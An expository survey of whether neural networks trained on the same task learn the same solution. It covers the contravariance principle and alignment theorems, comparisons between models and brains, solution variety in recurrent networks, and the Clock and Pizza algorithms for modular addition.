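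Cao and Yamins define task A as harder than task B if every solution to A also solves B. The solutions to A are then a subset of the solutions to B, so A has no more solutions than B. They call this principle a tautology. The definition leaves many tasks unranked. For example, sorting cards is neither harder nor easier than translating French, because a system could do either without the other.

A constraint can reduce the number of solutions without making the remaining ones more alike. Suppose we require the five parity methods to finish a row of four bits in at most two rounds. Only pairing and the table remain, and they have no intermediate values in common. The methods removed include the running flip and the multiplication of signs, which are the two most similar of the five.

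Cao and Yamins also think that a system can do a hard task only if it has the right functional parts in the right arrangement, so any two successful systems will share them. Swimming fins, for example, evolved in several separate lineages and resemble each other in ways related to swimming. They offer this argument as a heuristic about what hard tasks are usually like, and don't claim that any task has a unique solution. They also point out that a feature may be widespread in nature only because of historical accident or because development allowed few alternatives.

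Because of this principle, they advise against the common experimental strategy of simplifying a task as far as possible, working out how a system does it, and only then moving on to realistic versions. The simplified task may have many dissimilar solutions, so a model that does it well may work quite differently from the brain. They recommend starting with the difficult task, or at least using networks only just large enough for the chosen task.

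### When similar layers must match unit by unit

The informal principle doesn't specify how to measure difficulty or similarity. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) defines both and proves a version of the principle.

They compare two networks, A and B, layer by layer, using the numbers z that enter the nonlinear step. The networks are weakly aligned at a layer if one fixed formula translates A's numbers into B's for every input x:

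z_B(x) = T z_A(x) + a

Here T is a table of numbers and a is a fixed list of numbers. A translation of this form is called affine, and it must not map two different states to the same one. Strong alignment requires each number in A's list to correspond to a single number in B's list, apart from multiplication by a nonzero constant.

For example, suppose a layer of A has two units with values p and q. If the units of B hold p + q and p − q, the networks are weakly aligned, because one can recover p and q by adding and subtracting. They are not strongly aligned, since each unit of B mixes both of A's. If B's units held 3q and 2p instead, the networks would be strongly aligned.

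The measure of difficulty counts the units that a task requires. A ReLU unit counts as used if the inputs take its value to both sides of zero and the next layer gives its output a nonzero weight. A unit that is always positive only passes its value on, and one that is always negative contributes nothing, so neither needs a ReLU. For a layer ℓ, Yamins and Nayebi define

m_ℓ(ε) = the smallest k such that some network with at most k used units in layer ℓ reaches a loss of at most ε

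where the loss is the error that training tries to reduce, and the overall architecture stays fixed. Their first theorem then gives a lower bound on AxisAlign, the fraction of A's units in the layer that have an exact counterpart in B:

AxisAlign_ℓ(A, B) ≥ m_ℓ(ε) / d_ℓ

where d_ℓ is the number of units in A's layer. If the layer has 100 units and no network can do the task with fewer than 60 used ones, at least 60% of A's units must match units in B.

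The theorem requires that the two networks already be weakly aligned at layer ℓ and the next layer, that network A reach the loss ε, and that each counted unit cross zero somewhere that no other counted unit does. The alignment must also hold over a continuous region of activations, because the proof compares what happens immediately on either side of zero. The sixteen four-bit inputs produce only sixteen separate points, so the exact theorem doesn't apply to a network with only those inputs.

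The proof relies on the bend in a ReLU's graph at zero. In the example with p and q, keep q at 5 and let p rise from −1 to 1. The ReLU on p bends when p reaches 0, and this bend appears in A's next layer. Over the same range, p + q goes from 4 to 6 and p − q goes from −6 to −4. Neither of B's units changes sign, so B's next layer follows a straight line. An affine translation cannot make a straight line bend, and one that never merges states cannot remove a bend. The next layers of these two networks therefore cannot be weakly aligned. Weak alignment would require each of B's bends to occur exactly where one of A's does, so the matching units would be zero on the same inputs. Two affine functions that are zero in the same places are multiples of each other, which is what strong alignment requires.

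Real networks are never exactly aligned, so Yamins and Nayebi also prove an approximate version of the theorem. This version subtracts a penalty that grows with the alignment errors at the two layers, and it guarantees a match only up to a chosen accuracy. The penalty also depends on a constant that they have not yet calculated for any standard architecture. The theorem therefore predicts that the matching improves as the errors approach zero, but it doesn't yet give a number to compare with an experiment.

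### Working back from the last layer

So far the theorem has assumed that two neighbouring layers are weakly aligned, which is part of what the contravariance principle was meant to explain. The zippering theorems assume alignment only at the last layer compared. Yamins and Nayebi show that, for minimal networks, a match there forces a strong match in the layer before it, which forces one in the layer before that, and so on back towards the input.

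Each step of the proof writes the same later layer both as a weighted sum of A's nonlinear units and as a weighted sum of B's. If each unit's contribution to the sum is identifiable, the two sets of units must correspond. The proof would fail if different sets of units could add up to the same function. Minimality excludes most such cases, and randomly chosen weights would have zero probability of producing the rest. Training doesn't choose weights at random, so it might still produce these exceptions. Yamins and Nayebi see no reason why it would favour them, but they leave the question open.

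Errors can grow on the way back. The approximate theorem guarantees that the fraction of well-matched units at layer r is at least

1 − e² · (L_r² · … · L_{s−1}²) / ((1 − θ)² d_r)

where e is the error at the last layer s, θ is the required accuracy of each match, d_r is the width of layer r, and each L limits how much an error can grow in one step back. Take e = 0.01, θ = 0.9, 100 units, and L = 2 at every step. Five layers back, the theorem guarantees that about 90% of the units match. Ten layers back, the formula gives a negative number, so it guarantees nothing.

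Yamins and Nayebi reproduce an earlier experiment on image classifiers that shows the pattern the theorem is named after. The networks had the same architecture but different random initialisations. An affine map translated well between them before each nonlinear step, much worse after it, and well again before the next one. Yamins and Nayebi take this as a sign that the nonlinear units are necessary. For transformers, they show that individual parts match inside the MLPs and attention heads but not in the residual stream, where the networks need only be weakly aligned.

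### Spare capacity and larger networks

The theorems are about minimal networks, but trained networks often have more units than they need. Extra units weaken the first bound. If a task requires a network to use 60 units, the guarantee is 60% for a layer of 100 units and only 6% for a layer of 1,000. Two wide networks could still match much more closely than the bound guarantees.

Yamins and Nayebi reply that having many more weights than necessary is not the same as having many more units than necessary. They expect m_ℓ/d_ℓ to be moderate or high in real networks because layers are fairly narrow given the breadth of the tasks, and because larger language models continue to reach lower losses, which suggests that they use their additional capacity. This is plausible, but it doesn't measure the ratio, and larger models could improve while using a smaller share of their units. Yamins and Nayebi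 propose to estimate the ratio by removing units or retraining networks with narrower layers.

Harder tasks also tend to get larger networks, which undermines the argument's initial comparison between sets. Suppose a harder task raises the required number of units from 60 to 120, and engineers widen the layer from 100 units to 400 to be safe. The guaranteed match then falls from 60% to 30%, even though the task is harder by the theorem's own measure. The contravariance principle therefore supports a prediction about harder tasks only if the network stays the same size or grows more slowly than the demands on it.

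### Similar scores from different models

Neuroscientists have long used weak alignment to compare networks with brains. They record people's brain activity as they view images or videos, give a network the same images or videos, and fit a linear formula that predicts the recordings from the network's activations. Accurate predictions can look like evidence that the brain and the network share a solution, particularly if the task is hard.

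*Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) tested this inference by comparing 47 vision models with brain scans of ten people who had watched more than a thousand three-second videos. The researchers used linear prediction and representational similarity analysis (RSA), which checks whether pairs of videos that produce different responses in the model also produce different responses in the brain. The highest-scoring models had been trained on very different tasks, including predicting missing parts of videos, matching pictures with captions, and reconstructing three-dimensional scenes. For most brain regions, several models scored so close to the best one that the researchers counted them as equivalent. With only ten people the margins of error are wide, so some of these models may differ in ways that a larger study would detect. But under linear prediction,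 the best models also matched a brain region at least as well as another person's brain did, so the test had little ability to distinguish between them.

Höfling and colleagues then required a model of a visual region to reproduce both the region's activity and its profile of similarities to other regions. This profile describes how closely the region in one person's brain resembles each of the other regions in another person's, and it is stable from person to person. None of the models reproduced the profiles as well as another brain did, and the requirement sharply reduced the number of candidates for most regions. The video-prediction models, which had the highest scores overall, reproduced the profiles poorly for most regions.

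The result does not contradict the theorems, which assume nearly exact alignment at neighbouring layers and, for zippering, minimal networks. Nobody has shown that these models and brains meet those conditions. Höfling and colleagues accept that more constraints should leave fewer solutions, and they treat their profiles as another constraint. They doubt that better performance still brings models closer to the brain, citing recent work in which performance and similarity to the brain no longer rise together. They think moderate scores may reflect regularities of natural images that any good visual system picks up, and that brains and models could use those regularities in different computations.

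Yamins and Nayebi point out that RSA is sensitive to duplicate units, so a network with three copies of a unit can score differently from a network with one, even though both compute the same thing. They conclude that neuroscientists should worry less about choosing the right similarity measure, because the corrected measures should agree on hard enough tasks. Höfling and colleagues base their main analysis of profiles on RSA, so duplicates could account for some of the differences they found. Duplicates are less likely to explain their results with linear prediction, which can compensate for extra copies by giving them less weight. By that measure, the video-prediction models fitted the earliest visual area and higher areas about equally well, whereas a good model of the early area should fit the higher ones worse.

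## Which solutions training finds

Training reaches only some of the solutions that a task and its constraints allow, sometimes only a small fraction, because it starts from particular weights and changes them by a particular rule. In some experiments, dozens of networks all learned the same solution.

### Why training favours some solutions

Suppose a network multiplies its input x by w₁ and by w₂ and adds the results, and the correct output is 2x. Every pair of weights that adds up to 2 solves the task. Gradient descent, the step-by-step weight adjustment used in ordinary training, changes both weights equally here because both affect the error in the same way. If they start at 0 and 0, they end at 1 and 1. If they start at 3 and 0, they end at 2.5 and −0.5. Which solution the network reaches depends only on its starting weights.

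Regularisation, which adds a penalty to the error during training, can break such ties. A common form, weight decay, penalises the sum of the squared weights. This sum is 2 for the first pair and 6.5 for the second, so weight decay pulls the weights towards the equal pair from either starting point. The architecture also affects which computations a small change in the weights can produce. In modular addition, for example, the way attention works affects which algorithm networks learn.

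Even without a penalty, gradient descent tends towards simple solutions, which researchers call simplicity bias. Part of the reason is that the weights of successive layers multiply each other, so gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the size of the next. Small weights therefore grow slowly at first and then faster. Suppose that one pattern in the data makes its weights grow at twice the percentage rate of another's. If both sets of weights start at 0.001, the slower set is only at about 0.03 when the faster set reaches 1. If both start at 0.1, the slower set is at about 0.32. With a small initialisation, the network can therefore fit the task using its strongest pattern before the weights for the other patterns have grown enough to matter.

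Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and Robustness Partition the Solution Space for Memory in Recurrent Networks*, examine this bias in a task simple enough for mathematical analysis. A recurrent network receives a number z and must output z after a delay τ. Its activities x change according to

dx/dt = −x + Wx + b·u(t)

where u is the input, b holds the input weights and W holds the weights between units. The output is a weighted sum of the activities, with weights c. The network solves the task if

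cᵀ e^((W − I)τ) b = 1

where I is the table that leaves every list of numbers unchanged. A network of 100 units has 10,200 adjustable numbers, and this one equation is all they have to satisfy.

One solution stores z in a single pattern of activity that sustains itself and barely fades. Another passes z along a chain of patterns, amplifying it on the way, so that it reaches the output at the right moment. Qian and Pehlevan show that, under certain assumptions, gradient descent from small initial weights finds the first solution.

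The chain of patterns can use far less activity than the single pattern, but it needs much larger recurrent weights. For a delay of 10 and a single pattern that fades by about 1% per unit of time, the squared activity summed over time is about 61, because the pattern persists long after the network has answered. By the formula that Qian and Pehlevan derive, a chain of 100 patterns could reduce this to about 0.3, but the squares of its recurrent weights would add up to more than 18,000, compared with less than 1 for the single pattern. An animal that has to save energy might benefit from something like the chain, whereas ordinary training favours small weights. However, the networks that Qian and Pehlevan optimised most strongly for low activity were the most sensitive to noise.

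### Hundreds of networks on one task

Researchers can see how much learned solutions vary by training many networks on the same task with different random seeds, the numbers that determine each run's random choices, including the initial weights. In *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021) began with 10,000 networks, each with two units and four weights. Each network had to move from the state (1, 0) to the state (0, 1) in ten units of time, but the task did not specify what happened afterwards. Some networks came to rest near the target, some kept circling past it, and others passed through it once and faded to zero. Some solutions occupied isolated regions in the space of possible weights, so a network's initial weights largely determined which solution it reached.

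Turner and colleagues then trained 400 networks, with 20 to 50 units each, on each of three larger tasks. In the interval reproduction task, a network receives two pulses between 20 and 50 time steps apart and must produce its own pulse after the same interval. One network in effect starts a countdown from 50 at the first pulse. If the second pulse comes 30 steps later, it moves the network to the point in the same countdown where 30 steps remain. Another network's activity runs in a loop while it waits for the second pulse, and the network uses a separate set of states afterward.

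Both networks are right on the intervals used in training, but they behave differently on longer ones. If the second pulse comes too late, the first network's countdown runs out and the network responds before the pulse arrives, while the second network can keep going round its loop.

To classify all 400 networks, Turner and colleagues simulated each one for a long time and reduced its activity to a small graph of states and transitions. Four graphs covered 93% of the networks. When they tried to predict a network's graph from its activity on the trained intervals alone, the predictions reached a kappa of 0.37, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The predictions often confused two types of network that behave alike on trained intervals and differ only after the network produces its pulse. If a task covers only a stated set of inputs, those two types could be using the same algorithm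 for it, so the count of four depends partly on behaviour that the task doesn't specify.

Architecture also changed the mix of solutions. The most common solution among GRUs, recurrent networks with gates that control what they retain, was rare or absent among the 400 plain networks. But some solutions appeared in every architecture that Turner and colleagues tried.

Turner and colleagues found much less variety in a fourth task, context-dependent integration, in which a network keeps a running total of one of two input streams and ignores the other. The networks differed only in degree. They suggested that this task constrains a network more because it requires an informative output at every moment, whereas their other tasks require one only at the end.

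### What makes solutions more alike

Huang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied what increases or reduces the variety. They trained 3,400 recurrent networks on four tasks:

- Flip-flop memory: remember the last nonzero signal on each of several channels.
- Delayed discrimination: compare the strengths of two pulses separated by a delay.
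- Sine wave generation: produce a wave of a requested frequency.
- Path integration: keep track of a position from directions and speeds.

For each task they trained 50 networks of 128 units from different random starts, stopping each network when its error fell to a set threshold so that all performed about equally well. They then measured how much the networks differed in three respects. For behaviour, they took the standard deviation of the networks' errors on trials twice as long as those in training (or, in delayed discrimination, with delays twice as long). For weights, they measured the distance between two networks' recurrent weights after renumbering the units to match as closely as possible, because otherwise identical networks with their units listed in a different order would seem to differ.

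The third measure, Dynamical Similarity Analysis (DSA), compares how activity changes over time. It fits each network with a linear rule A that predicts the next step of an expanded record of its activity. The distance between networks X and Y is then

d(X, Y) = min over C of ‖A_X − C A_Y C⁻¹‖

where C is a rotation or reflection. Two networks whose activity traces the same circle at different speeds have the same shape but different rules, so DSA can distinguish them where a purely geometric measure might not.

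Guilhot, Wójcik and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Similarity Analysis Can Identify Compositional Dynamics Developing in RNNs*, tested DSA on networks trained on different numbers of subtasks before learning a combined task. Earlier work predicted which groups should be most alike, and DSA was the only one of three measures that matched the prediction. In simpler tests on simulated data, its advantage was slight, and its distances stayed well above zero even when the underlying dynamics were the same. A positive distance alone therefore doesn't show that two networks work differently. Huang and colleagues allowed for this by using comparisons of activity from the same network as a baseline.

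They made the tasks harder mainly by adding independent channels, so that a network had to solve several copies of the task at once. In delayed discrimination, they also tried a longer delay and an extra output for the size of the difference. The table summarises their results, including the effects of three other factors.

| What they compared | Harder task | Stronger feature learning | Wider network | Sparse or low-rank weights |
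|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour on longer trials | More alike | Less alike | More alike | More alike |
| Dynamics | More alike | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Weights | Less alike | Less alike | More alike | More alike |

Making the task harder affected dynamics in the same direction in all four tasks. The sizes of these effects cannot be compared between tasks, because the scale of DSA depends on settings that Huang and colleagues held constant only within each task.

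A network can learn by substantially reshaping its internal representations during training (feature learning) or by relying mostly on the random features it started with (lazy learning). Huang and Rajan (2026), in an online summary of the study, explain that harder tasks push networks towards feature learning. The weights then move further from their random starting values and end up differing more between networks, even as the networks compute in more similar ways. They also suggest that successful weight settings for harder tasks lie further apart to begin with.

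Huang and colleagues present these results as empirical support for the contravariance principle. The support is indirect, because the principle concerns which solutions are possible, while the experiment sampled only those that training found. Widening a network, for example, cannot remove possible solutions, because a wide network can imitate any narrower one by leaving its extra units unused. Yet the wider networks ended up more alike, as long as Huang and colleagues kept the strength of feature learning constant.

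With stronger feature learning, the networks' dynamics became more alike, but their errors on longer trials became more varied. Huang and Rajan suspect that such networks fit the training task too closely, which makes them very sensitive to changes in it.

### Steering networks away from the usual solution

The clearest evidence that training can miss solutions came later, from context-dependent integration, a task on which Turner and colleagues had seen little variety. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained 40 networks on this task, using ten seeds at each of four initialisation scales, the largest 150 times the smallest. All 40 learned the solution that earlier studies had reported, which uses two line attractors, one for each context. A line attractor is a line of states at which activity nearly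 stands still, so a position along it can store a running total. Each new input moves the network's state a little way along the line for the current context.

A linear formula could also translate one network's activity into another's almost perfectly, with small errors between networks initialised at different scales. From this similarity, a researcher could easily have concluded that the task has only one solution.

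Qian and Pehlevan then trained a new network with an additional penalty for resembling an old one:

L′ = L + λS

L is the ordinary error, λ sets the strength of the penalty (0.05 in the experiments), and S is the share of the old network's activity that a linear formula can predict from the new network's activity. S excludes the part of the activity that drives the output, because two networks that give the same answers must share it. A third network received a penalty for resembling either of the first two.

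Qian and Pehlevan used S to measure how well the new network predicts the old one. If the new network keeps the old solution but adds irrelevant activity, S doesn't fall, because the old solution can still be read out of the new network. If S had measured how well the old network predicts the new one, the added activity could have lowered the score without any change in how the network did the task. The old network would have predicted little of the new network's total activity.

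The penalised networks learned to integrate by oscillating. Their activity no longer moved along lines of nearly motionless states, and the two contexts differed in the shape of the activity's path rather than its location. A linear formula was enough to decode the context from the activity of ordinary networks, but the first penalised network required a nonlinear one to reach similar accuracy.

Two other tasks gave similar results. To remember three binary signals, ordinary networks use eight stable states arranged like the corners of a cube, while the penalised ones oscillate. In MemoryPro, a network has to remember an angle until it receives a cue to respond. Ordinary networks store the angle as a fixed position on a ring of nearly stable states, while the first penalised network keeps it in a rotating pattern. Turner and colleagues' explanation for the lack of variety fits MemoryPro less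 well than it fits integration, because the ordinary networks still converged on the same solution even though they had to report the angle only at the end.

The penalised networks are unlikely to be just poor copies of the usual solution, because they sometimes beat the ordinary networks on harder trials. The second penalised network did moderately better on context-dependent integration when the input was very noisy. On MemoryPro, the first did significantly better on trials that combined high noise with a long memory period, though it did worse on trials with a short one. The penalised networks usually performed slightly worse under the conditions used in training, so a sufficiently strict accuracy requirement might exclude them. Qian and Pehlevan examined only two penalised networks per task, which is enough to show that alternatives exist but not how many there are or how common each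 would be.

The 40 ordinary networks had therefore sampled a narrow part of a wider set of solutions. Changing the seed and the initialisation scale did not reveal the others, because simplicity bias led every run to the same kind of solution. When the penalty changed the training objective, the same architecture solved the task in another way.

### When separate runs learn different mechanisms

In other tasks, ordinary training does produce different mechanisms. Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026), in *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, trained 20 networks of 100 units each to switch between four rhythms named after brain waves (theta, alpha, beta and gamma, from slowest to fastest), which together span 4 to 50 cycles per second. A short pulse told the network which rhythm to produce. The training error depended only on what share of the power in the network's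 average activity fell in the right frequency band, so individual units could behave in any way that produced the right average.

All 20 networks learned the task, but they stopped the alpha rhythm in two ways when they switched to beta. In seven networks, the units' own alpha oscillations died down. In the other 13, the units kept oscillating in the alpha band but out of step with one another, so their oscillations cancelled out in the average. In one of these 13 networks, the units' alpha oscillations were on average almost twice as strong after the switch, although they had practically vanished from the output. Someone recording single units in that network could have concluded that it was still producing alpha.

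Other features were the same, or nearly the same, in every run. Each unit had a learned time constant, which sets how quickly it responds. When Yamaguti and Nakamura held the fastest 10% of units at their average activity, the median power of the beta and gamma rhythms fell to essentially zero. Holding the slowest 10% left 79% of the beta power and 96% of the gamma power. A rapid rhythm apparently requires fast units, but a network can remove a rhythm from an average in several ways. Yamaguti and Nakamura warn against drawing conclusions from a single run, because one trained network would not have shown which of its features were shared and which were particular to that run.

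Transformers can also learn different mechanisms for the same task. Li and colleagues trained language models to track objects as they were rearranged. Some models only combined the rearrangements in groups. Others first worked out whether the whole series amounted to an odd or even number of swaps, which for five objects narrows the 120 possible orders to 60.

Li and colleagues distinguished the mechanisms by patching activations and by training probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from a model's activations. If a model uses the odd-or-even shortcut, a probe should be able to read that information from its activations before the model has worked out the final order. Models that did not use the shortcut tended to learn faster and generalise better. Training on another task first could steer a model towards either mechanism because it changed the weights from which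 the model started the new task. Earlier training can therefore determine which solution a model learns, as random initialisation can.

### What agreement across seeds shows

If 40 networks all learn the same solution, other solutions are probably rare under that training procedure. An alternative that appears in 7% of runs has about a 5% chance of being absent from all 40 (0.93⁴⁰ ≈ 0.05). With only ten networks, the same is true of an alternative that appears in 26% of runs. The integration experiment used only ten networks at each initialisation scale, so the evidence about any one scale is weaker than the total of 40 suggests.

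These figures apply only to networks trained in the same way. Switching from plain recurrent networks to GRUs, adding a penalty or training on another task first can all change which solutions appear. How much networks agree also depends on what researchers compare. In the networks Huang and colleagues studied, the dynamics converged but the weights did not.

Agreement across seeds is weak evidence of how many solutions are possible. To find out, researchers have to search by means other than ordinary training, such as penalising similarity between solutions or trying very many settings directly. Paclet and Duprat describe a survey of twenty million versions of a model of a small rhythm-producing circuit in crustaceans. Versions whose connection strengths differed about a hundredfold produced the same rhythm.

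Disagreement is easier to establish than agreement, because two networks with different mechanisms are enough to show that the training procedure can produce both. In either case, studying a population of networks gives researchers only an expectation about the next one. Someone who knew that 13 of the 20 rhythm networks relied on cancellation would still have to examine a new network to learn how it stops the alpha rhythm.

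## Modular addition: from one algorithm to several and back

In modular addition, numbers start again from 0 once they reach a fixed limit, the modulus, as hours do on a clock. With a modulus of 12, 8 + 6 is 14, which wraps round to 2. The task has become a standard test case for mechanistic interpretability because mathematicians understand it completely and small networks can learn it perfectly. Researchers first described one algorithm that networks use for the task, then found another, and some now argue that the two are the same.

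### Adding angles: the Clock

Neel Nanda and colleagues gave the first detailed account in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). Their small transformers learned embeddings that place the numbers around a circle. For a modulus p, the number a becomes the point

(cos(wa), sin(wa)), where w = 2πk/p

The whole number k is the frequency, which sets the size of the step around the circle from each number to the next. On an ordinary clock face, p = 12 and k = 1, so each step is 30°. The number 8 lies at 240° and 6 at 180°, measured from the right-hand side of the circle.

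The network then adds the angles, but it has only the coordinates of the two points to work with. It can get the coordinates of the sum by multiplying them:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The points for 8 and 6 are (−0.5, −0.87) and (−1, 0). The formulas give (0.5, 0.87), which lies at 60°, the position of 2. Adding the angles directly gives the same result, since 240° + 180° = 420°, which is 60° past a full turn.

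Finally, the network compares the result with every possible answer c and gives it the logit

Q(c) = cos(w(a + b − c))

In the example, 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, scores −1. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this algorithm the Clock in *The Clock and the Pizza*. It depends on multiplying a quantity computed from a by one computed from b. An attention head can do this because it multiplies the information it brings in by a weight, and the information and the weight can come from different inputs.

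The networks use several circles at once, each with its own frequency. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, Nanda and colleagues found between three and eight frequencies. On a single circle, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. With 59 numbers on a circle at frequency 1, the right answer scores 1 and the numbers next to it score 0.994. At frequency 17, the closest scores belong to the numbers 7 away from the right answer, because 7 × 17 = 119, which is two full turns of 59 plus one step. At frequency 3, they belong to the numbers 20 away. Only the right answer gets the top score on every circle, so adding up the logits increases its lead. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the network as adding on many clocks at the same time, each turning at its own speed.

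### Averaging points: the Pizza

Zhong and colleagues asked what happens if attention cannot multiply. They trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59. In Model B, attention worked normally. In Model A, they fixed every attention weight at 1, so attention could only add up information from the two positions. Model A still learned the task and still arranged the numbers in circles, but it appeared to use a different algorithm, which they called the Pizza.

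The Pizza takes the midpoint of the two points on the circle. By the standard formulas for adding sines and cosines, the midpoint is

cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

For 8 and 6, this is (−0.75, −0.43), which lies at an angle of 210° and a distance of 0.87 from the centre. Doubling the angle gives 420°, which is equivalent to 60°, so the answer is again 2.

The doubling is necessary because pairs with the same answer can have midpoints on opposite sides of the centre. For example, 1 + 1 is also 2, and its midpoint is at 30°. The angles 30° and 210° lie on one line through the centre, and both become 60° when doubled. Each answer has its own line, and the area closest to each line looks like a pair of opposite pizza slices.

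A network can roughly double an angle without multiplying its inputs, because

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

and two ReLUs can compute an absolute value, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). In the example, the difference between the absolute coordinates of the midpoint is 0.75 − 0.43 = 0.32. The same calculation with axes turned by 45° gives 0.84 − 0.22, about 0.61. The point (0.32, 0.61) lies at about 63°, which is close enough to 60° to select 2, as 1 and 3 lie at 30° and 90°.

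The logits of the Pizza are approximately

Q(c) = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre, and it reduces the right answer's score in the example from 1 to 0.87. Zhong and colleagues showed that a factor of this form appears whenever a network combines the coordinates of a and b linearly and treats the two numbers alike. They therefore defined the Pizza by its pattern of logits rather than by any particular way of computing them. The networks they examined used more complicated sums than the one above.

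### Opposite numbers

The Pizza algorithm fails when two numbers are opposite each other. On the clock face, 1 lies at 30° and 7 at 210°, so their midpoint is the centre, which has no angle. The pairs 2 and 8, and 3 and 9, also have their midpoints at the centre, although the three sums have different answers (8, 10 and 0). The extra factor is zero in all three cases, so every answer gets the same logit.

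With a modulus of 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite on a circle, but some pairs come close. Other frequencies help because two numbers that are almost opposite on one circle can be close together on another. The three main circles in Model A had frequencies 17, 3 and 44. For two numbers that differ by 10, the extra factor is only 0.03 at frequency 3 and 0.13 at frequency 44, but it is 0.93 at frequency 17, so that circle can supply most of the answer. Model A got 32.8% of sums right when Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the embeddings, and 99.7% when they kept the three main circles.

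Model A also had three "accompanying" circles, each with steps twice as large as those of a main circle. On the clock face, doubling the steps puts 1 and 7 at the same point, 60°. The accompanying circle then favours the number whose usual position is opposite that point, at 240°. That number is 8, the right answer. Adding these circles raised Model A's accuracy from 99.7% to 100%. They seem to matter more early in training. In another network with constant attention, removing a similar circle after 600 passes through the training data reduced accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%.

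### The evidence for two algorithms

Zhong and colleagues used two measures to distinguish the algorithms. One of them, gradient symmetricity, compares how a logit responds to a small change in the embedding of a with how it responds to the same change in the embedding of b. The Pizza uses only the average of the two embeddings, so the responses should be identical. In the Clock, the effect of changing one embedding depends on the other, so the responses should usually differ.

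The other measure, distance irrelevance, tests for the Pizza algorithm's extra factor. It is the average spread of the correct answers' logits among pairs with the same difference a − b, divided by their spread among all pairs. A value near 0 means that this difference largely determines the correct answer's logit, while a value near 1 means that it has almost no influence.

| Measure | Pizza predicts | Clock predicts | Model A | Model B |
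|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | Near 100% | Clearly lower | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | Low | High | 0.17 | 0.85 |

They also isolated one circle at a time and compared Model A's logits with the two formulas. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the Clock formula about 75%. The 75% is weak evidence for the Clock, because the two formulas produce similar logits. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) generated artificial logits from each formula and found that the other formula explained 81% of their variance. The Pizza formula's 99% is better evidence, because it leaves almost no variance unexplained.

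To find out when each algorithm appears, Zhong and colleagues mixed the two kinds of attention. They replaced the learned attention weights M with

αM + (1 − α)J

where J consists entirely of ones and α is between 0 and 1. As α rose, the trained networks changed from the Pizza to the Clock over a narrow range. In wider networks, the change came at a higher α. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width benefits the MLP more than the attention, whose weights are still single numbers. With a width of 1,024 and normal attention, they found a Pizza after several attempts. Normal attention therefore does not guarantee a Clock.

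Model A's constant attention also carries out part of the Pizza algorithm by adding the embeddings together before they reach the MLP, so training mainly has to find the later steps. A network between the extremes could use the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others. A network with normal attention showed a Pizza-like pattern early in training that later faded.

Most networks fitted neither description. Among transformers that learned the task perfectly, only 34% of those with one layer passed a strict test for circular embeddings, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms of these networks for later study. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circle a robust regularity across studies of modular addition, but these percentages suggest that it is less universal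 than it appears from the networks researchers choose to analyse.

### An approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* tried to give a single description of the two algorithms, based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem lets us replace a sum with a large modulus by sums with smaller moduli that share no factors. To add 8 and 6 modulo 12, for example, we can use the moduli 3 and 4. When divided by 3, 8 leaves a remainder of 2 and 6 leaves 0, so the answer must leave 2. When divided by 4, 8 leaves 0 and 6 leaves 2, so the answer must again leave 2. Of the numbers from 0 to 11, those that leave 2 when divided by 3 are 2, 5, 8 and 11, and those that leave 2 when divided by 4 are 2, 6 and 10. The answer is 2, the only number in both lists.

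Mathematicians call such a list a coset. A modulus of 59 has no useful cosets because 59 is prime, so the paper introduces approximate cosets, which are runs of numbers that lie next to each other on the circle for one frequency. At frequency 17, the numbers around 30 are 16, 23, 30, 37 and 44. At frequency 3, they are 49, 10, 30, 50 and 11. Only 30 is in both groups. A network gives higher scores to numbers closer to the answer on each circle and adds up the scores, rather than crossing out candidates as in this example.

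The account rests on a model of what individual neurons (the units of an MLP) compute. Before its ReLU, a "simple neuron" with frequency f has the value

cos(2πf(a − s)/n) + cos(2πf(b − t)/n)

where n is the modulus and the shifts s and t determine which values of a and b excite the neuron most. Its output weights favour answers near s + t on the same circle. If all neurons have this form, the network needs surprisingly few frequencies. Suppose it draws m frequencies at random and adds up the cosines. With probability at least ρ, the right answer beats every other by more than δm if

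m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

With ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, four frequencies are enough for a modulus of 59, and seven are enough for a modulus of 3,481 (59 squared). This number grows with the logarithm of n, as does the largest number of factors into which the exact theorem could split a modulus. The theorem assumes logits without the Pizza's extra factor, but the measured number of frequencies followed a logarithmic curve in both Clocks and Pizzas.

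The experiments covered networks with one to four layers and many training settings. In most of them, replacing first-layer neurons with fitted simple neurons left accuracy unchanged. When the modulus was 66, a composite number, all the architectures tended to learn frequencies that produce exact cosets. MLPs with a single hidden layer and no trained embeddings were an exception to the logarithmic rule. They learned every available frequency (29 for a modulus of 59), and the paper does not explain why.

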